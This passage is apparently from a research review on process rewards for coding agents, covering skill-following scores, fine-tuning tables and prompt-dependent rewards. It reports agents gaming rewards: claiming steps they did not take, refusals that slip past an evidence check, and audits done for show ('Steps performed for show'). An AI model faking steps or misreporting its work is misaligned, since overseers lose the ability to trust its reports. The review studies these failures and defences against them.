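- Composition: it completes dependent steps in the right order and passes on their results.
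- Reflection: it makes the required checks before submitting.

The score for following is the sum of weight × completion × evidence over the key steps, divided by the sum of the weights. Completion is 0, 0.5 or 1. Evidence is 1 if the trajectory shows the agent did the step and 0 if the agent only claims it did. For example, a release skill might give running the tests a weight of 2, and updating the changelog and creating the tag a weight of 1 each. An agent that runs the tests and creates the tag but only claims to have updated the changelog scores (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

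The researchers mixed the right skills with five irrelevant ones, three of which looked similar to the right ones. Even strong models missed steps in this setting. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 77 percent for following the steps, and GPT-5.5 averaged 72 percent.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on selected runs. A run had to pass the task's final check and, in the main version, also score at least 0.95 on the skill-use criteria. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

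| Runs used for fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14 |
| Passed the final check | 6 | 18 |
| Also met the skill-use criteria | 24 | 32 |
| Same, but without the criterion for following | 10 | 16 |

Most of the improvement came from selecting runs by whether they followed the prescribed procedure. Selecting them by their final result taught the models little, which supports the idea that rewarding only results neglects procedure. The test tasks came from different families than the training tasks, so the models had to apply unfamiliar procedures.

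The training results measure whether the models solved the tasks, not whether they followed the steps more closely. All the percentages are multiples of two, which fits a test set of 50 tasks. With a test set of that size, the 4B model's gain would be eight tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning but haven't reported such an experiment.

### A different process each time

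Most process rewards for coding agents are based on a single idea of good work. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) rewards signs of progress, such as opening relevant files and avoiding repetition. In *Orchard* (2026), a model judge scores how well the agent checked its work, largely regardless of whether the hidden tests passed. Both kinds of reward can improve an agent's habits without making it more responsive to a user's plan.

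To teach a model to follow a plan, the reward has to depend on the prompt:

| What the agent does | Reward that always favours reproducing first | Prompt asks for reproduction first | Prompt asks for the patch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce, patch, validate | High | High | Low |
| Patch, reproduce, validate | Low | Low | High |

With the fixed reward, the model can learn the routine and ignore the prompt, but when the process varies, it has to read the prompt to earn a high reward every time. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) provides a way to write interchangeable rewards, which is one component of this varied training. One example rewards tests between edits, and another rewards submitting straight after the edits and penalises tests. Training on either alone would still instil a fixed habit, so a developer would have to switch between them from task to task and state the current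 process in the prompt.

Elkoussy and Perez similarly trained Qwen3-4B on 300 examples from 15 procedures that used their artificial tools. A procedure might require the model to fetch a list, send even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and combine the results. Half the reward was for following the procedure, a quarter for the correct answer and a quarter for similarity to a reference run.

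On two kinds of procedure left out of training, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers from 3 to 18 out of 39. Compliance also rose from 0.65 to 0.77 when familiar procedures used tools with new names. These results are the most direct evidence here that a model can learn to follow unfamiliar processes, but they come from one small model doing simple arithmetic. The researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so they can't rule out that a reward for correct answers alone would have raised compliance about as much, since getting the answer depended on doing the steps. In coding, an agent can often produce a correct patch without following the prescribed steps, so compliance may be harder to teach.

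### Steps performed for show

Rewarding a step can teach the agent to produce something that only looks like the step. The experiment with Python projects shows how easily this can happen, because a refusal that names no function contains nothing unsupported and so passes the check for evidence. Most of the larger models' improvement on that check under the stricter prompt came from such refusals.

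An extra review can also satisfy a process without changing the result. Mohsin and colleagues told the untrained model to audit its submitted patch up to three times and to assume that the patch was wrong. Between 78 and 85 percent of the audits changed no code. The agent resolved 184 issues with audits and 189 in a single attempt without them, and the single attempt took less than a quarter as many steps. Some of the audits may have been thorough, but rewarding the agent for auditing would reward careless audits too.

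Researchers have several defences against empty steps. SkillCoach gives no credit without evidence in the trajectory. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes penalties for commands that do nothing, scripts that only print fixed text, and commands repeated when nothing has changed. These rules never add reward, so the agent can't gain by adding steps.

Mohsin and colleagues give credit for process and edit placement only if the patch is correct or the verification score is positive. Without this condition, the resolution rate fell from 43.0 to 41.1 percent. They also count a faulty version as detected only when an assertion fails. When crashes counted too, the resolution rate fell to 39.6 percent. A loophole may remain, because a correct patch makes the agent eligible for process credit even if its reproduction test was poor.

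### Keeping useful exceptions

Rewarding strict adherence to a procedure can also train agents out of sensible departures from it. Elkoussy and Perez use a similarity score as part of the reward, and one extra tool call lowers that score from 1 to 0.37 (e^−1). A coding agent trained this way would lose reward for running an extra test, even a useful one. The procedures in their work are also fixed in advance, so the agent can't skip a branch when an earlier result makes it pointless.

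Putting too little weight on the result carries a similar risk. When Mohsin and colleagues reduced the weight of correctness relative to verification, the model became slightly better at judging patches, but its resolution rate fell from 43.0 to 38.9 percent.

Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as one training signal rather than as a score to maximise. A developer could also write the exceptions into the training prompts, for example "Reproduce the bug with a new test, unless an existing test already fails because of it." Only some training projects would have such a test, so the model would have to check before deciding whether to write a new one. Other prompts could require approval before any edit, with no exceptions, and the reward would penalise every edit made before approval, even if the patch was correct.
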